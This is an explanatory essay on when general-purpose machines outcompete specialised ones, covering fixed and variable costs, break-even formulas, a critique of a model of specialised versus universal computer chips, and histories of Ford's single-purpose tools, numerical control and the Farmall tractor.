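# When general-purpose machines beat specialised ones: the historical record and what it predicts for AI

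## What is a general-purpose machine, and what counts as winning?

A general-purpose machine is one that its user can switch among many jobs by changing its program, settings or attachments, without rebuilding it. A special-purpose, or dedicated, machine does one job or a narrow family of jobs. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom wanted Intel to make a set of chips for its calculators. Faggin, Hoff and their colleagues on the design team recall that Intel's engineers proposed a general-purpose processor that a program could turn into a calculator.

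Engineers and buyers have often had to choose between general-purpose and specialised machines, with mixed results. Programmable computers displaced most dedicated calculating equipment, and smartphones took over most uses of the pocket camera. But specialised machinery still makes engines and bottles, and chips designed for a narrow class of calculations have come back after decades in which general-purpose processors dominated. AI developers now face a similar choice between one model for many kinds of task and separate systems for separate fields. How useful the older cases are as a guide to AI depends a good deal on what "general" and "winning" mean.

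### A scale with three sources of generality

Generality is a matter of degree, as factory machinery shows. Koren (2006), in *General RMS Characteristics Comparison with Dedicated and Flexible Systems*, compares three ways of equipping a plant that cuts metal parts. A dedicated line makes a single part, such as one specific engine block, and several of its tools cut at the same time. A flexible system consists of computer-controlled machine tools and can in principle make any part that fits inside their working space. A "reconfigurable" system falls between the two and makes a family of similar parts, such as the cylinder heads of four-, six- and eight-cylinder engines. Koren invented the reconfigurable system, so claims about its merits call for some caution, but the order of the three by generality does not depend on those merits.

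Even a "general-purpose" machine can do only a limited range of jobs. A flexible machining system, for example, cannot sew a shirt. A fair comparison therefore has to name the range. For computer chips, the range is unusually wide. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) uses "universal" for processors that can perform many different calculations and "specialised" for those that do fewer things but do them better.

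The dedicated end has a formal definition, at least for machines that grasp and move objects. *Manipulating industrial robots* (1994), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a "fixed sequence manipulator" as one that follows a motion pattern "which cannot be changed without physical alteration". ISO's current vocabulary (2021) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". Together, the definitions suggest a practical test of whether the user can change the machine's job without altering its mechanism.

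A machine can get its generality from its program, its settings or its attachments. A program is a stored list of instructions, and a new list gives the machine a new job. Settings are adjustments that the maker built in, like the stitch selector on a sewing machine or the temperature dial on an oven. Attachments are parts that the user swaps, such as the whisk and dough hook of a kitchen mixer. Thompson and Spanuth describe a purer case of this last kind, the "home motor" of the early twentieth century. It was an electric motor that a household could fix to several of its hand-powered appliances in turn.

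Many machines draw on more than one of these. ISO separately defines a robot's arm, its task program and its "end-effector", which is the gripper, welding gun or spray gun at the end of the arm. The arm may suit thousands of jobs while the gripper fits one product. How general the installation is then depends on how cheaply its owner can replace the gripper and rewrite the program.

A robot that welds the same seam for ten years is still a general-purpose machine, because the definition concerns what the user could switch it to. But the owner has paid for an ability they haven't used. Koren explains that builders of general-purpose machine tools design them before anyone knows what part they will make, so they include every function a buyer might want. Koren calls the unused functions "a capital waste". These machines also cut with one tool at a time, which makes them slower than a dedicated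 station with several. A general-purpose machine's generality penalty is how much worse it does one job than a dedicated machine of the same cost and date.

### General-purpose technology is a different idea

Economists use a similar term, "general purpose technology", for a wider category. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a 1992 working paper, published as an article in 1995. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012) defines it as a technology that is widely used, is capable of continuing technical improvement, and enables complementary inventions in the industries that apply it.

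That definition does not require one machine to do many jobs. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, count the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship as general-purpose technologies because so much of the economy used them, although each does broadly one thing. They add that a technology, strictly, is a body of knowledge about how to make and use things, so no single machine, not even the dynamo, is the technology of electricity. Some entries on the economists' lists are not machines. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of an official American survey of science and engineering, includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

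A general-purpose machine also need not be a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense. A kitchen mixer with six attachments is a general-purpose machine, but it has not led to a cascade of inventions across the economy. The economic historian Alexander Field similarly criticised the economists' concept, citing the felt-tip pen as a "general-purpose" innovation of little consequence. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, think this test is a mistake because even electricity had a substitute in gas, and suppliers of the two competed for the household market in the 1930s. Some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, while others find a handful in every period.

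The useful part of the concept for the contest between machines is a feedback loop, which Thompson and Spanuth describe and credit to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Early buyers pay for a crude, expensive product, and its makers spend part of that revenue on improving it. The better, cheaper product attracts buyers in more industries, and their money funds the next round of improvements. Most products run out of new buyers or feasible improvements fairly soon, but a technology with uses in many industries can keep going much longer, as long as engineers keep finding improvements. The loop can also run backwards, with slower improvement attracting fewer new buyers and so leaving less money for research.

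The computer is both a general-purpose machine and part of a general-purpose technology, which is probably why people confuse the two terms. But a general-purpose technology can succeed even when a general-purpose machine that uses it fails. Electricity transformed the economy, but the general-purpose home motor lost to motors designed for and built into each appliance.

### The costs behind the choice

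Suppose a printer charges $200 for the design and printing plate for a wedding invitation, plus $1 for the card and ink for each copy. The $200 is a fixed cost, which the customer pays once, however many invitations the shop prints. The $1 is a variable cost, the cost of each additional unit. The average cost of an invitation is F/Q + v, where F is the fixed cost, Q is the quantity and v is the variable cost. Fifty invitations cost $5 each, and five hundred cost $1.40 each. This fall in average cost as the quantity rises is called an economy of scale.

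To switch from invitations to a restaurant menu, the printer has to clean the press, mount a new plate and run test sheets. The changeover cost is the labour, the spoiled paper and the lost time.

The shop accepts this cost because the alternative is a separate press for menus. Using one press for both is an economy of scope, which a textbook from Macmillan defines with an inequality. Let TC(Q1, Q2) be the total cost of producing Q1 units of one good and Q2 of another together. A firm has economies of scope if

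TC(Q1, Q2) < TC(Q1, 0) + TC(0, Q2),

that is, if making both together costs less than making each alone and adding up the bills. Knowledge Problem's *Economies of Scope Are Underappreciated* gives an example from the early power industry. When factories installed electric motors, they created a new demand for electricity that fell mostly in the daytime, and power companies could serve it with generators and wires they already had. Not every combination of products brings such savings. LibreTexts' *Economies of Scope and Joint Products* points out that the products need to be similar, or to share materials, facilities, processes or knowledge.

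The line between fixed and variable costs is less firm than the invitation example suggests. The Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* argues that "any alleged fixity depends purely on the length of time involved". A shop's rent is fixed this month, but over ten years the owner can move. A firm can avoid the whole price of a machine until it buys it. After that, it can't recover most of the money, so it will compare only the running costs of the old machine with the full cost of a new one. An outdated machine can therefore stay in use for years after buyers have stopped ordering its kind.

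Roughly, a dedicated machine pays off when one job is large enough to cover the whole cost of designing and tooling for it. A general-purpose machine pays off when several jobs can share it and changeovers cost less than sharing saves. Its maker also benefits, because it can design the machine once and sell it to customers with quite different jobs. Economies of scope for the users become economies of scale for the maker. Bresnahan makes a similar point about technologies in general, that reusing them in new areas brings society increasing returns to both scale and scope.

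### Products, components and counts

Whether a general-purpose machine has won can depend on whether we compare products or components. A modern washing machine is a specialised product that only washes clothes, and no household robot has replaced it. But the chip that controls it, which took the place of a purpose-built mechanical timer, is often a small general-purpose processor running a washing program. The smartphone is the reverse case, a general-purpose product full of specialised circuits, which manufacturers use partly because they drain the battery less.

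Whether to look at the product or its components depends on the question. A household deciding what to buy cares about the product, while a chip company cares about the component. In factories, the production line is a third level, above both. An engineer can arrange fifty general-purpose robots into a line that makes one car model and would be costly to convert to anything else. Many disagreements about whether generality won come from people looking at different levels.

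The choice of what to count can also mislead. IFR's *Industrial robots*, from the robot makers' trade body, describes annual statistics on installations of "multipurpose" robots in around 40 countries, based on ISO's definition, which excludes fixed automation. IEEE's *Industrial robots*, from the engineering society, counts a machine as a robot if users can retask it in software, which rules out a single-purpose transfer machine (which carries a part through a fixed series of stations). A rising count of robots therefore does not by itself show that robots have displaced fixed machinery, because sales of both could be rising. Showing displacement would require figures for both kinds of machine, preferably for the work they do, since one fast dedicated machine may make as many parts as several slower flexible ones.

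### The possible outcomes

With the level and the measure settled, a contest can end in several ways.

- Replacement. Buyers stop choosing one kind of machine for nearly all jobs. Usually people have in mind a general-purpose machine driving out dedicated ones, but the home motor shows that it can go the other way. Replacement is also rarely complete. Bekar and colleagues note that the three-masted sailing ship disappeared almost entirely, whereas the Victorian steam engine retreated into specialised niches.

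- Division of the market, by volume or by quality. Koren's comparison is a clear case of division by volume. A dedicated line is the cheapest choice if it always runs at 75% of its capacity or more and if one ignores the cost of product changes. For small quantities the flexible system is cheapest, and Koren recommends the reconfigurable system for larger quantities when demand is hard to predict. The 75% condition is demanding. Koren cites a study of one manufacturer of car components whose dedicated lines ran on average at only 53%. Division by quality is familiar from printing: most people print letters on a cheap home machine that also scans and copies, and publishers send art books to a commercial press.

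- Embedding. A manufacturer puts a general-purpose component inside a product that does one job, as with the processor in the washing machine. The dedicated product survives, and the maker of the general-purpose component gains a customer.

- Reversal. One side wins and later loses ground. According to Thompson and Spanuth, many early supercomputers used specialised hardware, until universal processors improved so fast that designing special chips was no longer worth millions of dollars. Universal processors then dominated until at least the mid-2000s, when their progress slowed and specialised chips became attractive again. Cave and colleagues see a longer pattern in computing, of alternating general-purpose and specialised waves. They suggest that when competition among the users of a general technology becomes fierce enough, a small advantage in one feature can decide who survives, and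 this creates a demand for what they call "limited-purpose technologies".

Any claim about which kind of machine won therefore needs a date as well as a level. For example, an observer in 1995 could reasonably have classified supercomputers as a case of replacement.

The cases that come to mind first are also a poor sample. People remember the slide rule because the electronic calculator replaced it. They are much less likely to remember a market that two kinds of machine have shared for fifty years, because no single event stands out. People also forget failed general-purpose machines, such as the home motor, which few have heard of today. A list of famous contests will therefore overstate how often one side won outright, and probably also how often the winner was the general-purpose machine.

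## When is a dedicated machine worth its cost?

If a product never changes and its maker knows how many it will sell, simple arithmetic settles the choice. Take an invented example. A manufacturer needs a metal part and can buy either of two machines. The dedicated machine costs $1,000,000, and each part then costs 10 cents. The programmable machine costs only $300,000, but it works more slowly and needs more attention, so each part costs 45 cents. The dedicated machine costs $700,000 more and saves 35 cents a part, so it recovers the difference after 2 million parts. In general, the break-even volume is

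Q* = (F_d − F_g) / (v_g − v_d),

where F is the fixed cost, v is the variable cost per part, and the letters d and g stand for the dedicated and the general-purpose machine. At 2 million parts either machine costs $1.2 million in all. At 1 million the programmable machine is $350,000 cheaper, and at 4 million the dedicated one is $700,000 cheaper.

The break-even volume depends heavily on the gap in variable cost. If an improvement cut the programmable machine's variable cost from 45 cents a part to 20, the break-even volume would rise from 2 million parts to 7 million. A general-purpose machine can therefore be cheaper for most orders even if its variable cost per part stays higher than the dedicated machine's.

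### Products that change

Now suppose the manufacturer expects to make five products, one after another. Each needs a new dedicated machine, whereas the programmable machine needs only a $50,000 changeover between products. The five dedicated machines cost $5,000,000, and the programmable machine and its four changeovers cost $500,000. Dividing the $4.5 million difference by 35 cents gives a break-even volume of about 12.9 million parts across all five products.

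That is about 2.6 million parts per product, not far above the original 2 million. The better choice depends on how many parts the manufacturer makes of each design, so the same total can favour either machine. For 5 million parts of a single design, the dedicated machine costs $1.5 million and the programmable one $2.55 million. If those 5 million parts are split evenly among five designs, the dedicated machines cost $5.5 million and the programmable one $2.75 million.

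The break-even volume also depends on how much of the old machine the owner can reuse. If half the value of each dedicated machine carried over to the next product, that volume would fall from 12.9 million to about 7.1 million.

*Costs And The Size Of Plants And Firms* (1943), the Committee on Price Determination's chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, gives Ford's Model T plant as an extreme case. Ford gave up almost all ability to change the product and got very low costs in return. One of its machines drilled holes of several sizes in the engine block from three directions at once. It was an excellent investment as long as Ford kept making the same block.

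### Demand that is hard to predict

Manufacturers usually have to buy machines before they know how much they will sell. In the example, each machine's cost rises in a straight line with quantity, so its expected cost depends only on average sales. If sales are equally likely to be 1 million or 4 million parts, the average is 2.5 million, and the expected cost is $1.25 million for the dedicated machine and $1.425 million for the programmable one. A firm that couldn't survive low sales with the dedicated machine might still choose the programmable one, but it would pay more on average.

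The answer changes when each extra unit costs more to make than the last, as happens when a plant runs beyond the output it was built for and has to pay for overtime, breakdowns and rushed deliveries. The American economist George Stigler analysed this case in a 1939 article, and *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* (Weiss, 2001) quotes his central point. A plant that is certain to make X units a week will have lower costs at X than a plant designed to be "passably efficient" anywhere from half of X to twice X, though few plants can be certain of their output.

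The invented figures below show weekly costs for four plants. Three are built for one level of output each, and the fourth is built to handle all of them. Each level is equally likely.

| Plant | 500 units | 1,000 units | 2,000 units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for 500 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $31,000 | $16,000 |
| Built for 1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $22,000 | $13,000 |
| Built for 2,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 | $14,000 |
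| Flexible | $6,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 | $11,000 |

The flexible plant has the lowest average cost, even though at each output some rigid plant is cheaper by $1,000 or $2,000. This is because the rigid plants are so expensive at outputs they were not built for. An engineer who compared the plants one output at a time would always reject the flexible one.

Stigler wrote about the quantity a plant makes. General-purpose machinery makes it economical to change to another product, which the Committee on Price Determination treats separately, but the same reasoning applies. If the three columns stood for products instead of quantities, the flexible row would describe a general-purpose machine that does every job a little worse than a dedicated one but spares its owner the cost of buying the wrong dedicated machine.

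The two are easy to confuse, because a larger market can favour either the flexible or the dedicated machine. Weiss gives each plant a total cost of f + cq², where q is output, f is the fixed cost and a smaller c means that costs rise more gently with output. The flexible plant has the higher fixed cost and the smaller c, so a larger market favours it. In the metal-part example, the dedicated machine had the higher fixed cost, and a larger market favoured that machine instead. Whether flexible machinery suits small quantities therefore depends on what kind of flexibility it has and which machine has the higher fixed cost.

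The statistical evidence that flexibility is valuable is more about firms and industries than machines. Fiegenbaum and Karnani (1991) studied over 3,000 companies in 83 industries between 1979 and 1987. They found that small firms varied their output more than large ones and could thereby make up for higher costs, especially in volatile industries that need a lot of capital. Weiss, using data on 299 American manufacturing industries from 1962 to 1989, found flatter cost curves in faster-growing industries and in food manufacturing. Weiss suggests that food companies need to adjust quickly because perishable goods are expensive to store. If so, companies whose goods keep well have less need for a flexible plant. A bolt maker, for example, can run a rigid line at a steady rate and use its stock to meet changes in demand.

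A firm can also buy both kinds of machine. The Committee describes power companies that owned both hydroelectric and steam plants. Hydroelectric plants cost more to build and less to run, so the companies used them to meet constant demand and started the steam plants only at the peaks. Railways similarly kept old freight cars for the busy season. A factory can likewise use dedicated machines for its steady work and general-purpose ones for work that varies.

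### Sharing machines among jobs

General-purpose machines have a further advantage when a firm has several jobs that come up at different times. Suppose a workshop has ten jobs, each needing a machine for one hour in five, at random and independently of the others. The workshop would need ten dedicated machines, each idle four-fifths of the time. If general-purpose machines can do all ten jobs, five are enough in 99.4% of hours. The workshop could pay almost twice as much for each general-purpose machine as for each dedicated one and still spend less on equipment.

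The generality penalty reduces this saving. If every job takes 50% longer on a shared machine, the workshop needs seven machines to keep the same level of service. Changeovers use up hours too. The saving also depends on the jobs coming at different times. If all ten come in the week before Christmas, the workshop needs ten machines whether or not they are interchangeable.

Idle dedicated machinery is common enough for this to matter, as the half-used lines in Koren's car-component example show.

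### When the general-purpose machine keeps improving

All these calculations assume that next year's general-purpose machine will be no better than this year's. That may be roughly true of metal presses, but it was badly wrong for computer chips for decades. In their 2018 working paper, Thompson and Spanuth modelled the choice between a specialised chip and general-purpose ones that keep improving, and they kept the model in the version published in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* in 2021.

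In the model, a user can spend a sum of money on one specialised chip, or spend the same sum over the years on a series of universal chips, replacing each after m years. The specialised chip's performance stays constant at P_s. The universal chips start at a lower performance, P_u, and improve by a fraction λ every year. After t years their performance is P_u(1 + λ)^t, or equivalently P_u e^(rt), where r = ln(1 + λ) is the same growth expressed as a continuous rate. Improvement of 48% a year gives r = 0.392, and 8% a year gives r = 0.077.

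Let T be the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the user supplied with universal ones. Over those years the specialised chip delivers P_s × T units of computing. The universal series delivers the area under its rising curve:

∫₀ᵀ P_u e^(rt) dt = P_u (e^(rT) − 1) / r.

The specialised chip wins if its total is at least as large. Dividing both totals by P_u T gives the condition

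P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

The left side is the speed-up from specialising. The right side is the average performance of the universal series over T years, as a multiple of its starting performance.

The remaining step is to find T, which is m multiplied by the ratio of the two prices. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip carry the same percentage markup, so the ratio of prices equals the ratio of costs. Hardware experts told them that the variable cost of a chip, κ (kappa), is about the same for both. Intel's accounts suggested that a universal chip's share of fixed costs roughly equals its variable cost, which makes its total cost 2κ. A specialised chip costs κ plus its share of the total fixed cost F, spread over the N specialised chips made. So

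T = m × (κ + F/N) / 2κ = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN)).

Their inputs are m = 4 years, F = $30 million and κ = $50. The $30 million is for a specialised chip made with an older generation of manufacturing technology, and the latest generation as of 2018 would cost about $80 million. They take the improvement rate from official US figures, which give 48% a year for 2000 to 2004 and 8% for 2008 to 2013.

We can check this with a tenfold speed-up, 167,000 chips and the 48% rate. F/(κN) is 3.59, so T is 2 × 4.59, or 9.2 years. Then rT is 3.60, and (e^3.60 − 1)/3.60 is 9.9, almost exactly the assumed speed-up. The table gives the break-even quantities and the value of T each implies.

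| Speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | T in years | Chips needed at 8% a year | T in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

(With these rounded inputs the formula gives about 84,000 for the last case, a difference too small to matter.)

On these figures, specialised chips are much easier to justify when general-purpose chips improve more slowly. In the early 2000s, a specialised design with a market of 83,000 chips was worth its cost only if it ran a hundred times faster than a general-purpose chip. A few years later, a speed-up of about two was enough for the same market. Each speed-up corresponds to a fixed value of rT, so when r falls to a fifth of its earlier value, a specialised chip with the same speed-up has five times as long to earn back its cost.

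### How far to trust the thresholds

The column of years includes periods far longer than anyone would keep a chip. With only 15,000 chips made, each specialised chip carries $2,000 of fixed cost on top of its $50 variable cost, while a universal chip costs $100. One specialised chip therefore costs as much as 20.5 universal chips, which would last 82 years if used one after another for four years each. The model also leaves out interest, which hardly matters over three years but matters a great deal over eighty. At 5% a year, the present value of paying $100 every four years for 82 years is about $550, far less than the $2,050 that the specialised chip costs at the start.

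The model also assumes that the specialised chip's speed stays fixed while universal chips improve. Thompson and Spanuth defend this by arguing that when the owner upgrades the specialised chip, the new one will benefit from the same progress in manufacturing, and the user will face the same choice again. This is reasonable when T is three years or even nine. But if universal chips improve by 8% a year for 82 years, they end up about 550 times as fast as they began, and the model assumes the owner keeps the original specialised chip throughout.

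One way to test the thresholds is to assume that both kinds of chip last four years and that the user can run several universal chips side by side. A specialised chip then wins if its speed-up exceeds the ratio of its price to a universal chip's. The break-even quantities become about 3,000 chips for a hundredfold speed-up, 32,000 for tenfold and 200,000 for twofold. The original thresholds at 8% improvement are therefore too high for very large speed-ups, about right for tenfold ones and too low for small ones.

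The improvement rate has no effect in this version. It matters in the original because an owner has to keep an expensive chip in service while universal chips improve. It would also matter because chips take time to design, which neither version includes. Google needed 15 months to develop its first chip for neural networks. In that time, universal processors gain 63% at the faster rate and 10% at the slower one.

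*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for data centres that likewise avoids assuming a very long life. Under this rule, a company at least breaks even if it spends more than twice the chip's development cost on the computation and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation, including electricity and hardware. The saving is then at least half the bill, which is more than the development cost. In the paper's example, a video site spends $30 million a year on converting videos and could develop a chip for $10 million. Even if the chip only halved the bill, the first year would cost $25 million, including development.

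Khazraee and colleagues argue that most published designs for specialised chips exceed the factor of two by orders of magnitude, so the real obstacle is the fixed cost. To lower it, they propose using an older manufacturing process and giving up some of the excess speed. A set of masks, the patterns that print a circuit onto silicon, costs about $65,000 for the oldest process they examined and $5.7 million for the newest. Masks are only part of the development cost, and in some designs a small part. But any reduction in the fixed cost also lowers the break-even number of chips in Thompson and Spanuth's formula, because the two are proportional. Moving from their $30 million to the $80 million of the latest technology would multiply every threshold by 2.7.

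The figure of 1,000,000 chips has a different problem. At that quantity a specialised chip costs $80, including $30 of fixed cost, and is twice as fast as the $100 universal chip, yet the model has the two just breaking even. This happens because the model assumes, for mathematical convenience, that buyers of universal chips get every improvement as soon as it appears, even though they replace a chip only every four years. Thompson and Spanuth reply that many users are always replacing some fraction of their computers, but then most of their computers are always somewhat out of date. If performance rises only when the user buys a new chip, the threshold for a twofold speed-up falls from 1,000,000 to about 350,000 at the 48% rate, and from about 84,000 to 68,000 at the 8% rate. The slowdown still makes specialising much easier, but it lowers the threshold by a factor of about five instead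 of twelve.

The biggest doubt is about the improvement rates. Thompson and Spanuth treat 48% and 8% as yearly gains in performance per dollar. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, an article on the same official statistics, gives them as yearly falls in price, and so does a chart label in the 2021 version of Thompson and Spanuth's own paper. If the price of a given performance falls by 48%, a dollar buys 92% more performance, not 48% more. At that rate, the model's threshold for a tenfold speed-up in the early 2000s would be about 340,000 chips, twice the published figure, and a twofold speed-up would not be worth its cost at any volume. The correction hardly changes the 8% case, so on this point the published figures probably understate the contrast between the two periods.

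A second correction works in the opposite direction and is larger. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimates that the prices of desktop processors, adjusted for performance, fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official price index showed 8%. The index follows the price of each chip model over time. This worked in 2000 and 2001, because Intel cut the list price of every model within a year of its introduction. By the end of the decade Intel had largely stopped doing so, and buyers benefited mostly from better new models at similar or lower prices, a gain the index mostly missed.

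Using 43% in the formula where Thompson and Spanuth used 48% gives thresholds of about 75,000, 148,000 and 790,000 chips. These are only slightly lower than in the early 2000s, so the dramatic shift almost disappears. Improvement did slow on any measure. Byrne and colleagues found that processor performance rose 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. But if their price estimates are right, slower improvement explains less of the return of specialised chips than the model suggests. The formula is still useful for showing how speed-up, volume and improvement trade off against each other, but its particular thresholds deserve much less confidence.

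### The cost of switching

A user who moves to a specialised chip usually has to rewrite software as well. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 a line, assuming a programmer earns $75,000 a year, plus 30% for taxes and benefits, works 1,780 hours a year and writes five lines an hour. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would therefore cost $1.1 million. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million, assuming it could be adapted at all.

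This spending adds to the fixed cost F in the formula. For a tenfold speed-up at 8% improvement, the smaller program raises the threshold from 27,000 chips to about 28,000, while a program the size of Office raises it to about 470,000. Small, heavily used programs are therefore much better candidates for special hardware than large ones.

The same cost also discourages users from going back. If the 100,000-line program runs on universal chips, its owner will move to specialised ones only if they promise to save more than $1.1 million. After the move, universal chips would have to become more than $1.1 million cheaper than specialised ones to justify a second rewrite. When the costs of the two are within $1.1 million of each other, the owner stays with whichever chip the program already uses. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that even if universal processors began to improve quickly again, winning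 back the users who had left would take longer and require greater gains. These figures assume a programming cost of $11 a line, an estimate for programmers writing code by hand in 2018. Cheaper rewriting would reduce the saving needed to justify a switch in either direction.

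## How did the contest go for machine tools, tractors and electric motors?

Ford's first Model T factory, on Piquette Avenue in Detroit, relied mostly on general-purpose machine tools. When the company decided to make only one model, it began to buy or build dozens of special-purpose tools, including one that only painted wheels, according to Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*.

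### Ford's single-purpose tools

Dedicated tools made parts more uniform as well as cheaper. In the nineteenth century, makers of clocks and sewing machines employed skilled "fitters" to adjust supposedly identical parts until they went together. A tool that makes only one cut, with a fixture holding each part in the same position, can repeat that cut so closely that the parts need no fitting. Ayres (1987), in *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, traces the goal of interchangeable parts to France in 1717 and thinks a Singer sewing-machine factory in New Jersey was probably the first to reach it, in the 1880s. Ford then applied strict quality control to car parts, so that workers on the moving assembly line of 1913 could put them together without fitting.

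*Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1989), a published version of the same work, gives some of the clearest cost figures, for the 600 machining operations on a V-8 engine block in 1975. A mass-production plant did them for about $25, with one minute of labour. In a job shop, which makes small orders on general-purpose tools, they took skilled machinists 600 minutes and cost at least $2,500. Part of this hundredfold gap came from heavier use of the machines, which spent 22% of the year's hours cutting metal in mass production and only 6% in a typical job shop.

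The dedicated tools were expensive because their makers built them one at a time. Designing an engine plant took about 60,000 hours of engineering. Ayres estimates that engine plants might cost as little as a hundredth as much if manufacturers could mass-produce them like engines.

Ford stopped making the Model T on 26 May 1927, after about 15 million cars. The cheapest version cost $290 by then, but buyers could get a better car from Chevrolet for not much more, or a better-equipped used car for the same money (*The End of Model T*, 2008). Ford's factories stood idle for six months while the company prepared the Model A, at a reported cost of $1 million a day (WardsAuto). Many of the old tools had no further use. The museum The Henry Ford (2020) describes its Ingersoll milling machine as the only survivor of the custom-designed production tools at Ford's Highland Park plant, though that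 doesn't show how many of the others Ford scrapped in 1927 rather than later.

A six-month shutdown at $1 million a day comes to about $180 million, or $12 for every Model T made. If the single-purpose tools saved more than $12 a car, which seems likely, they were worth having despite the shutdown. This estimate is very rough. It leaves out the price of the new tools and the customers Ford lost for good, but it also attributes the whole shutdown to the tools, even though Ford had closed the plants before developing a successor to the Model T.

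General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, kept more adaptable tools than Ford. It presumably saved less on each car, but it could change its models more cheaply. Ford's approach was better as long as buyers wanted the cheapest possible new car, but by the mid-1920s many would pay a little more for better equipment and styling.

American engine plants remained inflexible long afterwards. Ayres reports that in the 1970s, car makers could not convert their eight-cylinder engine plants to six-cylinder engines. Each plant had hundreds of cutting tools in fixed positions, linked mechanically to work in step.

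### Numerical control

Numerical control moved some of a machine tool's instructions from metal into a program. Earlier automatic tools followed a cam or template, a piece of metal whose shape guided the cutter, so making a different part required a new one. Numerically controlled tools read a sequence of positions and speeds from a tape. The US Air Force paid for the first experiments, between 1948 and 1953, and manufacturers began selling the controls in 1955.

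Twenty years later, few factories had many of these machines. An inventory of 1976–78 found about three million metalworking machines in the United States, of which under 3% had numerical control. By 1983, according to Ayres, just over 103,000 machines had it, or about 5% of the total.

The early controls were expensive and hard to program, and they left most of the work to people. The US General Accounting Office, in a comparison that Ayres reproduces, divided the machining of a part into seven steps, from moving the workpiece to the machine to unloading it. A basic numerically controlled machine automated two of them, setting the speeds and controlling the cut. A "machining centre", which also changed its own tools, automated four. Only a flexible manufacturing system, which linked several machines under one computer, automated all seven. Because a job shop's machines spent so little of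 their time cutting, better control of the cut could bring only limited savings.

Conventional methods were also improving. In the 1950s, when Swedish machinists first made helical rotors for compressors, each rotor took up to 200 hours. By 1979 it took 26 minutes, and none of that improvement came from numerical control.

The 5% figure understates the success of numerical control. Machine tools last for decades, and many of the older ones in the count were no longer used for production. Numerically controlled machines made up a third of new purchases in 1983 and produced much more than 5% of output, although nobody knew exactly how much. Numerical control improved mainly because electronics became cheaper. By the late 1980s, a $1,500 microcomputer far outperformed a minicomputer that had cost $30,000 in 1974.

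Numerical control also competed mostly with other general-purpose machines. Ayres shows it in use alongside manual tools for large, complex parts in batches of one to ten, such as those for aircraft. For batches of more than about 200 large parts or 10,000 small ones, manufacturers used dedicated machinery. A programmable machine could therefore take nearly all the work of the manual lathe without taking much from the engine plant. (Robots and transfer lines, which did compete for high-volume work, come later.)

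### The tractor and the jobs it couldn't do

Tractors and teams of horses are both general-purpose because they can use different attachments, such as ploughs, harrows and mowers, but in 1920 horses were more versatile. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, American farms had over 24 million horses and mules in 1910, or three or four for the average farm.

The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. Ford's much smaller Fordson followed in 1917. It cost $750 at first and $625 from January 1921, according to AgWeb's *Tractor Trendsetter*. In 1922 Ford cut the price again, to $395, when many rivals were charging about $1,000. The Fordson could pull a plough or a harrow, and tractors of this type could also drive stationary machinery, such as a thresher, with a belt. But it sat too low to pass over growing plants, so a farmer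 couldn't weed between rows of corn with it without destroying the crop.

*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) quotes a 1922 study by Gunlogson, which found that ordinary tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn. A corn farm needed five or six horses in total, and the jobs the tractor couldn't do still required four to six. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell one or two horses at most, and possibly none.

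A machine that does 38% of the jobs may save much less than 38% of the cost, because the farmer still had to own enough horses for the most demanding job left to them and feed them all year. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a mature horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland. A 1922 estimate put tractors on only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states. Gross concludes that these tractors could not have replaced horses on corn farms at any price.

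Manufacturers tried selling a separate motorised cultivator for row crops, but it was expensive. International Harvester, the largest maker of farm machinery, worked instead on one tractor for all field jobs. In 1921 executives voted to stop funding the project, but the company's president rescued it with a special fund. International Harvester built about 200 prototypes of the resulting tractor, the Farmall, in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925, which may be why historians give both years for its introduction.

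The Farmall had high ground clearance, and the farmer could adjust the distance between its wheels to suit the crop rows. It could plough, cultivate and harvest. It also had a power take-off, a rotating shaft that drove an implement's moving parts directly from the engine. Competitors copied the design, and they and other firms developed new implements for it.

From 1925 to 1930, the four largest manufacturers made about 759,000 tractors of the older type and 146,000 general-purpose ones. Over the next ten years, they made 167,000 of the older type and 816,000 general-purpose ones. Historians disagree about when the shift happened. Gross uses serial numbers from these four firms and finds that general-purpose models made up more than 85% of output between 1933 and 1940. Olmstead and Rhode use domestic sales figures and put the share at only 38% in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Different definitions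 and coverage may explain some of the gap, and both sources show that the older type had almost disappeared from production by 1940.

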